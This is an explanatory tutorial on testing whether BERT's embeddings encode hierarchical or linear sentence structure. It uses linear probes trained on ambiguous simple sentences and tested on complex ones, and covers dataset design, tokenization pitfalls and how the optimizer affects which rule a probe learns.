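# Testing whether BERT represents hierarchical or linear sentence structure with simple training sentences and complex test sentences

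## Hierarchical and linear rules, BERT and probes

BERT is a language model, a neural network for processing text, that Google released in 2018. It computes a list of numbers for every word in a sentence, which other programs can use to classify text or answer questions about it. Nobody designed these numbers by hand, so researchers have to find out by experiment what information they contain. One question is whether they reflect how words group into phrases or only word order. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) tested this in *Open Sesame* by training a small classifier on simple sentences, where grouping and order lead to the same answer, and testing it on complex sentences, where they lead to different answers. The classifier mostly relied on grouping to find a verb, but gave mixed results with nouns.

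One way to try to pick out "will" in both "the cat will sleep" and "the cat that can meow will sleep" is to take the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can", "will", "would" or "could"). This works for the shorter sentence, which has only one auxiliary, but picks "can" in the longer one. Taking the auxiliary of the main clause picks "will" in both.

Following that instruction requires knowing how the words group. "The cat that can meow" is a single phrase, the subject of the sentence, and it fills the same slot as "the cat" in the short version. Its head noun, the noun that the rest of the phrase describes, is "cat". Inside the subject, the words "that can meow" form a relative clause, which has its own verb and auxiliary. Brackets show the nesting: [the cat [that can meow]] will sleep. "Can" belongs to the relative clause and "will" to the main clause, however long the relative clause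 is. Linguists call this nested grouping the phrase structure of the sentence.

A hierarchical rule picks a word by its place in the phrase structure, while a linear rule picks a word by its order in the string. For nouns, a hierarchical rule can pick the subject noun, which is the head noun of the main clause's subject, and a linear rule can pick the first noun. Both rules pick "bee" in "the bee can sting", but in "the queen bee can sting" the hierarchical rule picks "bee" and the linear rule picks "queen".

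| Sentence | Linear rule picks | Hierarchical rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| the cat will sleep | will (first auxiliary) | will (main auxiliary) |
| the cat that can meow will sleep | can | will |
| the bee can sting | bee (first noun) | bee (subject noun) |
| the queen bee can sting | queen | bee |

A sentence is disambiguating if the two rules give different answers for it, because the correct answer then shows which rule is right. The distractor is the word ("can" or "queen") that the linear rule wrongly picks in such a sentence.

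### BERT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built the model from a stack of identical layers. Before the first layer does anything, a program cuts the sentence into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. "Cat" is one token; "queen's" becomes two, "queen" and "'s". Each token then receives an input vector, a list of numbers that is the sum of three others:

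input vector = token vector + segment vector + position vector

The token vector depends only on which token it is, and the position vector depends only on where the token is in the input. The segment vector marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts that BERT processes together, so all tokens have the same segment vector when the input is a single sentence.

Lin and colleagues call this sum the pre-embedding. The pre-embedding of "will" in the longer cat sentence encodes the word itself and its position, sixth in the sentence. It contains nothing about a relative clause, since no other word has contributed to it yet. Lin and colleagues conclude that whatever BERT represents about word order must come from the pre-embeddings, and that its layers must produce any representation of phrase structure.

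The layers do this by self-attention. For each token, a layer computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the input, and mixes information from them into the token's vector in proportion to those weights. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own weights. The next layer repeats the process on the new vectors, so after a few layers the vector for "will" can contain information from "cat", "that" and "can". BERT uses words to the left and right of each token, whereas OpenAI's GPT, also from 2018, used only words to the left. The vector that BERT computes for a token at a given layer is called an embedding, so a word in a sentence has one embedding per layer.

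Devlin and colleagues released BERT in two main sizes, both small by the standards of 2026. BERT-base has 12 layers, embeddings of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads per layer and 110 million adjustable weights. BERT-large has 24 layers, embeddings of 1,024 numbers, 16 heads per layer and 340 million weights.

BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly to fill in missing words. The training program chose 15% of the tokens at random and made BERT predict each of them from its context. It replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT also had to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. The text had no labels for phrases or clauses, but tracking them can still help a model predict missing words. For example, recognizing that "bear" is the subject in "the bear by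 the trees eats" helps a model predict "eats" and not "eat", although "trees" is closer to the verb.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a word or sentence from a model's embeddings, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema had used such classifiers on earlier kinds of network under the name "diagnostic classifiers", and Lin and colleagues kept the name. Their probe was about as simple as a classifier can be. It multiplies each number in an embedding e by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

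score = σ(w · e + b)

Here w is the list of learned weights (768 for BERT-base), and σ is the squeezing function. A high score for "will" means the probe classifies it as the main auxiliary.

The probe is deliberately simple. It receives one embedding at a time, so it cannot detect whether another auxiliary came earlier or whether "that" opened a relative clause. If it still identifies main auxiliaries in complex sentences, the information must already be in the embedding of that one word. A large classifier with access to the whole sentence could have learned the grammar itself, so its success would have been weak evidence about what BERT encodes.

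Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on a random portion of their labelled examples and measuring its accuracy on the rest. This guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't distinguish between two rules that agree on every example. If every sentence in the collection is like "the cat will sleep", a probe that follows the linear rule and a probe that follows the hierarchical rule give identical answers on every held-out sentence, and both score 100%. Lin and colleagues tested their probes on 10,000 held-out sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, and accuracy was near-perfect at every layer of both BERT models.

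Natural text would not solve the problem either if few of its sentences distinguish the two rules. If one sentence in a hundred does, a probe that always follows the linear rule still scores 99%, which most people would take for mastery of the grammar. The few disambiguating sentences in the training half would also give the probe some evidence of which rule is correct.

Splitting the sentences by type solves this problem. The probe trains on an ambiguous training set of simple sentences, for which the linear and hierarchical rules give the same answer. It is then tested on a generalization set of complex sentences, for which the rules give different answers. There, a probe that follows the linear rule picks "can" and one that follows the hierarchical rule picks "will", so their scores differ.

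### The poverty of the stimulus

The design comes from a dispute about how children learn grammar. Noam Chomsky noted in 1965 that English speakers form questions by a hierarchical rule, and from 1971 on he used this to argue that part of grammar is inborn. To turn "the dog in the corner is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who heard only such questions could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. For "the dog that is in the corner is hungry", the main-clause rule gives "is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", which no English speaker would say.

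Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, set out the reasoning as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People arrive at the grammar of their language either through inborn biases or by learning from data.
2. Learners prefer hierarchical rules to linear rules that are just as simple.
3. The language that children hear favours neither kind of rule.
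4. So the preference is inborn.

This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, where "stimulus" means the speech a child hears. Experimental evidence supports the second premise. In 1987, Crain and Nakayama had children aged three to almost six ask a Jabba the Hutt figure questions, such as whether "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" is happy, and none of the children moved the wrong "is".

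Most of the dispute has been about the third premise. Chomsky had claimed that a person could go through life without ever hearing a disambiguating question. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, found such questions in every body of text they checked. The fifteenth question in their *Wall Street Journal* sample was one, and the adults around a two-year-old named Nina produced three in a single recorded session, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?". Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least 1% of questions are disambiguating. They applied this rate to a child at the low end of a well-known survey, who hears 10 million words by the age of three. If utterances average four words and 30% of them are questions, that child hears 750,000 questions, about 7,500 of them disambiguating. They added that even if this estimate were ten times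 too high, the child would still hear 750, and nobody had shown that 750 were too few.

Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that finding such sentences is not enough; one has to show that there are enough of them to learn from. For a yardstick they took another thing that English-speaking children settle at about three, that a sentence needs a subject. The telling evidence there is sentences with "there" in subject position, which made up about 1.2% of a sample of adult speech to children. Evidence for the question rule should be about as common if children learn it from data by the same age. In all of Nina's recordings Legate and Yang counted 14 disambiguating questions among 46,499 sentences, or 0.03%, forty times below the yardstick. (They print the rate as 0.068%, but that is the share among questions only, about eighteen times below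 it.)

At Nina's rate, Pullum and Scholz's hypothetical child would hear about 500 disambiguating questions among 750,000 by the age of three. That is not far from the 750 in their pessimistic case, so the disagreement is more about what a learner can do with these questions than about how many there are. The yardstick is weaker than it looks because it assumes that two rules children master at the same age need the same amount of direct evidence, when a learner might get help from elsewhere. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that counting can mislead in both directions, because a learner may draw on sentences that nobody thought to count or may treat the few clear cases as noise.

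The dispute is still open. Chomsky co-wrote a defence of the poverty of the stimulus argument in 2011, and recent work trains networks on child-sized amounts of text instead of counting sentences. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) removed the disambiguating questions, about 0.2% of sentences, from text of 10 to 50 million words. Transformer networks trained on the remainder ranked the correct question above the wrong one 54 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting the removed sentences back at their natural rate did not help. Yang and colleagues correctly count the result as above chance, but a crude statistical model that only tracks runs of five words scored 57 to 61% on the same questions, so the result is weak evidence that the networks had learned the hierarchical rule.

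Legate and Yang also pointed out that "first auxiliary" is only one of infinitely many wrong rules that fit the simple questions. "Last auxiliary" fits them too, and so does "the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number", given the right examples. A rival rule is any rule, other than the intended hierarchical one, that fits the training sentences. A test that excludes one rival rule may not exclude others.

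### A probe in place of the child

If children's experience is hard to measure, an experimenter can instead teach a learner only ambiguous examples, then test which rule it applies to unambiguous ones. Warstadt and Bowman call this the "poverty of the stimulus design". They cite Wilson's 2006 work on people learning artificial languages and find forms of the design in studies of neural networks from 2001 on. McCoy, Frank and Linzen used it in 2018 on networks they trained from scratch on ambiguous sentences, and Lin and colleagues adopted their idea for probes on BERT.

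Probing BERT addresses a different question from Chomsky's, which concerned a child who has yet to hear a disambiguating sentence. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, more than thirty times what a child hears by the age of five, and they include complex sentences of every common type. Only the probe's training set lacks them. Because the experimenter has left them out, the dispute over how rare they are in speech to children doesn't affect the test. For the same reason, the test can include "the queen bee can sting". Sentences of that kind are common in ordinary English, as Lin and colleagues note, so they would be weak evidence for inborn grammar.

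The test measures how prominent a feature is in an embedding, and so how readily a simple probe picks it up. During training, the probe can reach a near-perfect score by relying on whatever marks a word as the first auxiliary or on whatever marks it as the main auxiliary, and the labels favour neither. If the probe then picks "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep", BERT's embeddings contained an easily found feature that separates main auxiliaries from embedded ones. The probe cannot show whether BERT got that feature from its training text or from the way its layers are built.

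## Choosing the two rules and building the sentences

The split between training and test sentences has to be exact. For a sentence s, let H(s) be the position of the word that the hierarchical rule picks, and L(s) the position of the word that the linear rule picks. The two sets then have to satisfy:

H(s) = L(s) for every s in the ambiguous training set

H(s) ≠ L(s) for every s in the generalization set

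The labels follow the hierarchical rule in every sentence, so the word at position H(s) gets a 1 and every other word gets a 0. A probe that has learned the linear rule therefore scores 100% on sentences like those in the training set and 0% on the generalization set.

Even a few training sentences that distinguish the two rules can affect which one a model learns. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of an ambiguous training set with such sentences. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on about 30 billion words, needed few or none of them to settle on the grammatical rule. That experiment used fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights, so a probe may react differently. Still, 0.1% of the training set that Lin and colleagues used is only 40 sentences, and a carelessly written generator could easily produce that many.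 In the generalization set, a probe that follows the linear rule will be marked correct on every sentence where the two rules agree.

H and L are positions, so "the cat that can swim can sleep" counts as disambiguating even though both auxiliaries are "can", because the probe has to choose between the fourth word and the sixth. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, couldn't use such sentences because their networks generated the question itself, and "can" at the front would have fitted either rule.

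Lin and colleagues built one test for auxiliaries and two for nouns:

| Task | Training form | Test form | Correct word | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | the cat will sleep | the cat that can meow will sleep | will | can |
| Subject noun, compound | the bee can sting | the queen bee can sting | bee | queen |
| Subject noun, possessive | the bee can sting | the queen's bee can sting | bee | queen |

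The noun tests needed new kinds of sentences because the subject noun was always the second word in McCoy and colleagues' language, so its sentences couldn't be used to distinguish "the subject noun" from "the second word" or "the first noun". The new sentences use compounds and possessives, which put another noun before the subject noun.

In some experiments, two rules give the same answer even though they pick different words. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studies a task in which a network puts "my zebra behind the peacock smiled" into the present tense. The verb should agree with the subject, "zebra", but a network that uses the nearest noun, "peacock", also produces "smiles", because both nouns are singular. Changing "peacock" to "peacocks" makes the two rules produce different verbs. This approach doesn't work for a probe that labels individual words,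 because labeling "zebra" with a 1 would reveal which rule is right.

### The published grammars

Lin and colleagues generated their sentences from context-free grammars, which are lists of replacement rules. A program starts with the symbol for a whole sentence and keeps replacing symbols until only words are left. Lin and colleagues print the grammars in their appendix. The one for the main auxiliary looks like this, with the symbols spelled out:

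| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Subject Predicate |
| Subject | Det Noun; *or* Det Noun Prep Det Nominal; *or* Det Noun Clause |
| Predicate | Aux IntransVerb; *or* Aux TransVerb Object |
| Object | Det Nominal; *or* Det Nominal Prep Det Nominal; *or* Det Nominal Clause |
| Clause | Rel Aux IntransVerb; *or* Rel Det Nominal Aux TransVerb; *or* Rel Aux TransVerb Det Nominal |
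| Nominal | Noun; *or* Adjective Nominal |

Det stands for a determiner such as "the" or "my", Prep for a preposition such as "near", and Rel for "who" or "that". Intransitive verbs ("sleep") take no object, and transitive verbs ("comfort") take one. The vocabulary has 73 words, and all its nouns name animals. It doesn't contain "meow" or "sting", and it lists "eat" only as an intransitive verb, so the printed grammars can produce only "the cat will sleep" from Lin and colleagues' table of example sentences. The derivations below use only words from this vocabulary.

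| Step | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subject Predicate | Subject Predicate |
| 2 | Det Noun Predicate | Det Noun Clause Predicate |
| 3 | the cat Predicate | the cat Clause Predicate |
| 4 | the cat Aux TransVerb Object | the cat Rel Aux IntransVerb Predicate |
| 5 | the cat will comfort Object | the cat that can swim Predicate |
| 6 | the cat will comfort Det Nominal Clause | the cat that can swim Aux IntransVerb |
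| 7 | the cat will comfort the fish Clause | the cat that can swim will sleep |
| 8 | the cat will comfort the fish Rel Aux IntransVerb | |
| 9 | the cat will comfort the fish that can swim | |

The derivations diverge at step 2, where the subject of the test sentence takes a relative clause. This step replaces Subject with "Det Noun Clause" (NP_M → Det N RC in the original notation). The program must use this replacement in every test sentence and never in a training sentence.

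That one restriction is enough to satisfy both conditions. Training subjects then contain no auxiliaries, and every predicate begins with one, so the first auxiliary is always the main auxiliary. In a test sentence, a relative clause comes before the predicate, and all three kinds of relative clause contain exactly one auxiliary, so the first auxiliary is never the main auxiliary. Relative clauses on the object can stay in the training sentences because they come after the main auxiliary.

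The grammar also supplies the labels. The main auxiliary always comes from Predicate and any others come from Clause, so the program can record the label as it builds each sentence, without parsing it afterwards.

For the subject noun, the restriction is instead on the noun part of the subject, which has two versions. The simple version is a noun with any number of adjectives ("small bee"). The extended version also allows a possessive ("dog's bee") or one of six compounds: "worker bee", "worker ant", "race horse", "queen bee", "german dog" and "house cat". Training sentences must use only the simple version. They can still include relative clauses on the subject, because in "the bee that can hurt the ant will sleep" the subject noun is still the first noun.

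Using the extended version for the test sentences isn't enough, though, because it can also produce a plain noun. If a program chose among its four replacements with equal odds, a third of the results would contain neither a possessive nor a compound. The two rules would agree on those sentences, so a probe that followed the linear rule would score 33% instead of 0%. Lin and colleagues describe test sentences in which the subject noun always follows another noun, so they presumably filtered the output. Such a filter would miss "german dog", where "german" is an adjective, so the first noun is "dog" and both rules pick it.

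Each task had 40,000 training sentences, 10,000 development sentences of the same kind, and 10,000 sentences in the generalization set. The development set tests whether the probe has learned the task at all, so its sentences must not also appear in training. But the grammar can easily produce repeats, because six determiners, 25 distinct noun forms, four auxiliaries and nine intransitive verbs yield only 5,400 sentences like "the cat will sleep". If every choice in the grammar were equally likely, a quarter of the training and development sentences, or 12,500, would have this form, and more than four in five of those in the development set would also appear in the training set. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by allowing no repeats within or across their sets. Lin and colleagues don't mention doing so. Repeats can't affect their generalization set, because none of its sentences has a form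 that occurs in training.

### Simple sentences that exclude rival rules

The training sentences have to be consistent with the linear rule, but they should rule out as many other wrong rules as possible. Suppose every training sentence were like "the cat will sleep". Then the main auxiliary would also be the last auxiliary, the third word and the only auxiliary. A probe could get a perfect score on these sentences if it could only tell auxiliaries from other words, and its choice between "can" and "will" in a test sentence with both would be arbitrary.

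Slightly longer sentences fix this, and the published grammars can produce all of the following without breaking the first condition:

| Task | Rival rule | Training sentence that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | any auxiliary | the cat will comfort the fish that can swim |
| Main auxiliary | last auxiliary | the cat will comfort the fish that can swim |
| Main auxiliary | third word | the cat near the dog will sleep |
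| Subject noun | second word | the small bee can sleep |
| Subject noun | last noun | the bee can hurt the ant |
| Subject noun | noun just before the first auxiliary | the bee near the ant can sleep |

The last row is easy to overlook. In "the queen bee can sting", the noun just before the auxiliary is "bee", which is the correct answer. If the training set had no prepositional phrases on subjects, a probe could pass the noun test by picking the noun just before the auxiliary, a linear rule that nobody had considered. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) likewise varied the position of the main auxiliary so that a network could not find it by counting words.

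These sentences also have to be common enough to influence the probe. In the frequencies McCoy and colleagues published in 2018, about a fifth of the training questions came from sentences with a relative clause on the object. If the share were one in a thousand, "any auxiliary" would be wrong so rarely that following it would barely raise the probe's training loss. Even with the published grammars, some rival rules still fit the training sentences, so a builder should list them.

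The probe's training set can leave out sentences with relative clauses on the subject, because BERT's pretraining data already contains plenty of them. Networks trained from scratch do need them. McCoy and colleagues trained their networks to copy some sentences unchanged and turn others into questions. They included relative clauses on the subject in the copied sentences because the training data would otherwise have been consistent with a language that doesn't allow them. Qin and colleagues later found that none of their 50 training runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied sentences had no such clauses, whereas runs in which every copied sentence contained one strongly favoured it.

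### Depth and distance

Test sentences should differ from the training sentences only in the feature that makes the two rules give different answers. If they are also longer and more deeply nested, the probe can fail for those reasons instead.

In the published grammar, a relative clause can't contain another one, so nesting in the main-auxiliary test stays shallow. The grammar also partly controls for the distance between subject and auxiliary. "Near the dog" and "that can swim" are both three words long, so "will" is the sixth word in both "the cat near the dog will sleep" and "the cat that can swim will sleep". The training sentences therefore already include auxiliaries that far from their subject. But Lin and colleagues allowed any number of possessives in a row, as in "the dog's cat's bee can sleep", which adds nouns that neither rule picks. In this example, the linear rule picks "dog"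 and the hierarchical rule picks "bee", so a probe that picks "cat" is following neither.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured how much depth and distance can reduce a probe's accuracy. They used a different kind of probe, one that predicts which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, on BERT-large and two newer models. They trained it on ordinary annotated text and tested it on 80,000 generated sentences with one to three levels of nesting. To vary distance alone, they inserted adverbs, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", which separate the verb from its subject without adding another noun. A distance of three words cut accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deeper nesting had a similar effect even where the subject and verb were adjacent.

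Lin and colleagues' probe reads one word at a time, so these figures don't apply directly here, but they are still a good reason to start with a single level of nesting and report results for deeper sentences separately. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that three levels are already unusual in real language and hard for people to understand, so a failure at that depth would be difficult to interpret.

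A probe can make errors on the test sentences because their structure is unfamiliar, whichever rule it has learned. Warstadt and colleagues checked for this with sentences that had the unfamiliar structure of their test sentences but remained ambiguous between the two rules. For the main auxiliary, "the cat that sleeps will swim" could serve as this check. Its subject contains a relative clause, but the sentence has only one auxiliary, so both rules pick "will". If a probe gets it wrong, the cause is something other than which of the two rules it learned.

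### The same words in each role

The main-auxiliary grammar draws "can", "will", "would" and "could" from the same list for both the main clause and the relative clause, so the probe cannot identify the main auxiliary from the word alone. If "will" were always in the main clause and "can" always in the relative clause, the probe could ignore the rest of the sentence. These four auxiliaries also have the same form after singular and plural subjects. "Do" and "does" would give a further clue, because in "the cats that the dog does comfort do sleep", only "do" agrees with "cats". When McCoy and colleagues switched to auxiliaries that agree with their subjects in 2018, all six of their network designs became more likely to choose the main auxiliary. In 2020 they dropped test sentences in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural.

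Compounds fail this check. The animal words "bee", "ant", "horse", "dog" and "cat" occur as subject nouns in training, but "queen", "worker", "race" and "house" never occur there, so a probe might choose "bee" simply because it is an animal. Possessives pass because the same animal words can appear before and after the "'s".

An alternative is to use different words in training and testing. Warstadt and colleagues, whose vocabulary had over 3,000 entries, did this where a task depended on particular words, such as irregular past-tense verbs, so that a model could not succeed by memorising a list. This would be awkward for the main auxiliary because English has few auxiliaries to divide between training and testing. 
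Using every auxiliary in both main and non-main roles also already prevents the model from identifying the main auxiliary by the word alone.

### Labels and BERT's tokenizer

A grammar produces words, but BERT computes embeddings for tokens, so the labels have to be transferred from words to tokens. This can go wrong with possessives. According to Google's guide to the BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the tokenizer splits off every punctuation mark, so "johanson's" becomes "johan", "##son", an apostrophe and "s" (the "##" marks the continuation of a word). Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, the documentation for another version of the tokenizer, describes the same treatment of punctuation. "Queen's" should therefore be three tokens, although Lin and colleagues state that the tokenizer always keeps "'s" as a single token, which would make it two.

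BERT's tokenizer splits "queen's" into three tokens ("queen", the apostrophe and "s"), so "bee" is the fifth token in "the queen's bee can sting". A program that counted "queen's" as two tokens would put the label on the fourth, "s". Since the training sentences contain no possessives, this mistake would affect only the generalization set, where the probe would seem unable to find the subject. Google's guide avoids the problem by tokenizing each word separately and keeping a list of where each one starts.

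A long or rare word causes a related problem, because the tokenizer may break it into pieces and the experimenter must then decide which piece carries the label. Diego-Simón and colleagues average the pieces into one embedding. Avoiding such words is easier. Lin and colleagues' grammar closely resembles McCoy and colleagues' 2018 grammar, but it uses short, common animal names instead of "salamanders" and "tyrannosauruses".

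### What generated sentences gain and lose

A program can produce as many sentences of a rare type as the test needs. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that a collection of hand-parsed text may contain too few difficult sentences, or none. They also see an advantage in somewhat artificial sentences. In natural text, meaning and habitual word pairings often reveal the answer. For example, a reader of "the dog that the man can see will bark" can match "bark" to "dog" without using any grammar. Choosing words at random removes most of these clues.

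It also produces implausible sentences like "the worm that can dress the lion would read". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter, because plausibility is unrelated to the features being tested and shouldn't affect a model that encodes grammar. The evidence is mixed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tested whether a sentence raises the probability a model gives to the same structure in the next one, using grammatical nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", and concluded that models' encoding of structure is not fully independent of plausibility. But Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of individual words had little or no effect on their probes. Implausible sentences are a bigger concern when a probe scores low, because a probe that succeeds on them has done so without help from meaning.

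There are three ways to make the sentences more sensible without giving up control. Marvin and Linzen wrote separate templates for living and non-living subjects. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) starts from words that more than one author has checked, has a language model fill in plausible phrases, and asks human judges to rate a sample for grammar and for meaning. A test of BERT should use a different model to fill in the phrases, because BERT would choose words that it already expects. A third option is to sort real sentences, such as the image captions in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023), into ambiguous and disambiguating groups.

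### Checklist before training a probe

Most mistakes in a dataset are visible before any embedding exists, and a short program can find them.

1. Write both rules as code and run them on the finished sentences, independently of the generator. Count the disagreements in the training and development sets and the agreements in the generalization set. All three counts should be zero.
2. Write five or ten rival rules as code too, including "last auxiliary", "third word" and "noun just before the auxiliary". Any rule that scores close to 100% in training needs more sentences that contradict it, or a note that the test can't exclude it.
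3. For every word, count how often it is the correct answer, the distractor or neither, separately for each set. Look for words that appear in only one role.
4. Search for duplicate sentences within and across the sets, and list how many sentences of each type remain after removing them.
5. Run BERT's own tokenizer on every sentence and print the token that carries the 1. It should be an auxiliary or a noun every time, never an apostrophe or part of a word.
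6. Compare sentence length, nesting depth and the distance from subject to auxiliary in training and testing. Where they differ, add matched sentences or split the results.
7. Set aside some ambiguous sentences with the structure of the test sentences, like "the cat that sleeps will swim".
8. Read a hundred random sentences from each set. "German dog" passes an automatic check that treats every listed compound as two nouns, but a person who reads it will probably notice.

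## Training the probe and scoring its answers

Once the sentences have passed these checks, an experimenter can run them through BERT and train the probes. Lin and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Freeze BERT's weights, so that training changes only the probe.
2. Run every sentence through BERT and store the embedding of each token at every layer, together with its pre-embedding. BERT-base yields 13 vectors per token and BERT-large yields 25.
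3. Train a separate probe for each layer and another for the pre-embeddings. Each probe makes one pass through the 40,000 training sentences (one epoch) with a training algorithm called Adam and a learning rate of 0.001.
4. Run each probe on the generalization set. The token with the highest score in a sentence is the probe's answer, and its accuracy is the share of sentences in which that token is the right one.

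The probe is a perceptron with a sigmoid output, which is the weighted sum and squeezing function σ described earlier. For BERT-base, it has 769 adjustable numbers, made up of 768 weights and the constant b. Each layer has its own probe so that layers can be compared, and the probe on the pre-embeddings is a baseline.

BERT also adds a marker token before the first word and another after the last, so a program has to shift the labels by one place and either label the markers 0 or leave them out.

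### The loss for one sentence

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the cross-entropy loss. For one sentence it is:

loss = −Σ [ y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence, y is a token's label (1 or 0), and ŷ is the probe's score for it. Suppose a half-trained probe gives the four words of "the cat will sleep" the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05:

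| Token | Label | Score | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.05 | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 |
| cat | 0 | 0.10 | −ln 0.90 = 0.105 |
| will | 1 | 0.80 | −ln 0.80 = 0.223 |
| sleep | 0 | 0.05 | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 |

The total loss is about 0.43. A probe that gave every word 0.5 would have a loss of 2.77, and one that swapped the scores of "cat" and "will" would have a loss of about 4.0, because the loss is high when the probe is confident and wrong.

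### From scores to an answer

The loss evaluates each token separately as a main auxiliary or not, but scoring takes the token with the highest probability in the sentence as the probe's answer. If a probe assigns 0.90 to "can" and 0.95 to "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep", it has in effect classified both as main auxiliaries, but its answer is "will" and is scored as correct. Accuracy depends only on how the tokens rank, so b has no effect on it because b is the same for every token.

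The classifier in *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?*, also from 2019, received only the final-layer embeddings of auxiliaries and judged each one independently, so a score of 0.90 for "can" would have been an error. Accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

A probe that could recognize auxiliaries but not tell them apart would be right 50% of the time. This is a more useful baseline for guessing than the 14% expected from picking at random among the seven words of "the cat that can meow will sleep". It also helps to record whether each wrong answer was the distractor or some other word, because only choosing the distractor is evidence that the probe follows the linear rule.

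### One embedding at a time

The probe receives one embedding at a time, so any information that marks "will" as part of the main clause must already be in the vector for "will". The words of a sentence are compared only at the end, after the probe has reduced each one to a single number.

A probe can imitate the linear rule using only a word's identity and position, even though an auxiliary is the first one only if no other came before it. The pre-embedding encodes both, so the probe can give higher scores to auxiliaries and to words that come early in the sentence. "Can" is the fourth word of the test sentence and "will" is the sixth, so "can" scores higher. Word and position provide no similar shortcut to the hierarchical rule. A probe could pick "will" by favouring late auxiliaries, but the training sentences already exclude that rule.

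### When two rules fit equally well

The training labels are consistent with both the hierarchical and the linear rule, so the loss does not distinguish between them. What the probe learns therefore depends on how strongly the embeddings encode each feature and on the training algorithm.

As a made-up example, suppose an embedding consists of just two numbers. The first is h if the token is the main auxiliary and 0 otherwise. The second is l if the token is the first auxiliary and 0 otherwise.

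| Token | Embedding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "will" in "the cat will sleep" | (h, l) | 1 |
| every other token in training | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep" | (h, 0) | 1 (test) |
| "can" in the same sentence | (0, l) | 0 (test) |

Start with both weights at zero and train by plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change reduces the loss. For the cross-entropy loss, a token with embedding e changes the weights by:

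Δw = η (y − ŷ) e

where η is the learning rate. Tokens with the embedding (0, 0) leave the weights alone. The main auxiliary has label 1 and a score below 1, so it always adds a positive multiple of (h, l). However long training continues, the weights are therefore w = c · (h, l) for some positive number c. In the test sentence, before b and the squeezing function, the two auxiliaries score:

"will": w · (h, 0) = c h²

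"can": w · (0, l) = c l²

The sizes appear squared because a larger feature gets a larger weight in training, and that weight then multiplies the same feature at test time.

When h = 2 and l = 1, the untrained probe gives every token 0.5, so one step on "the cat will sleep" with η = 0.1 produces the weights (0.10, 0.05). In the test sentence, "will" then gets 0.20 and "can" gets 0.05, so the probe picks "will". More training raises both numbers but keeps their ratio at four to one. When h = 1 and l = 2, the weights are (0.05, 0.10), and the probe picks "can" because it gets 0.20 and "will" gets 0.05. Both probes are perfect on the training sentences, but the first scores 100% on the generalization set and the second scores 0%.

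### What changes under Adam

Lin and colleagues trained the probe with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, which evens out the steps. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues note in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

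In the illustration, the gradients of the two weights stay in the ratio h to l throughout, and Adam's division cancels that ratio. The two weights therefore remain equal, and the scores of "will" and "can" are proportional to h and l. The same word scores higher as when the scores were proportional to h² and l², but by a smaller margin.

The winner can change if a feature is spread over several numbers, as features in real embeddings usually are. Suppose the hierarchical feature is a single number of size 3, and the linear feature is four numbers of size 1. Gradient descent adds up squares, while Adam adds up plain sizes:

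| Hierarchical feature | Linear feature | Gradient descent ("will" : "can") | Adam ("will" : "can") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 : 1, picks "will" | 2 : 1, picks "will" |
| 1 | 2 | 1 : 4, picks "can" | 1 : 2, picks "can" |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 : 4, picks "will" | 3 : 4, picks "can" |

In the last row the embeddings are identical, and the choice of training algorithm alone moves the accuracy from 100% to 0%.

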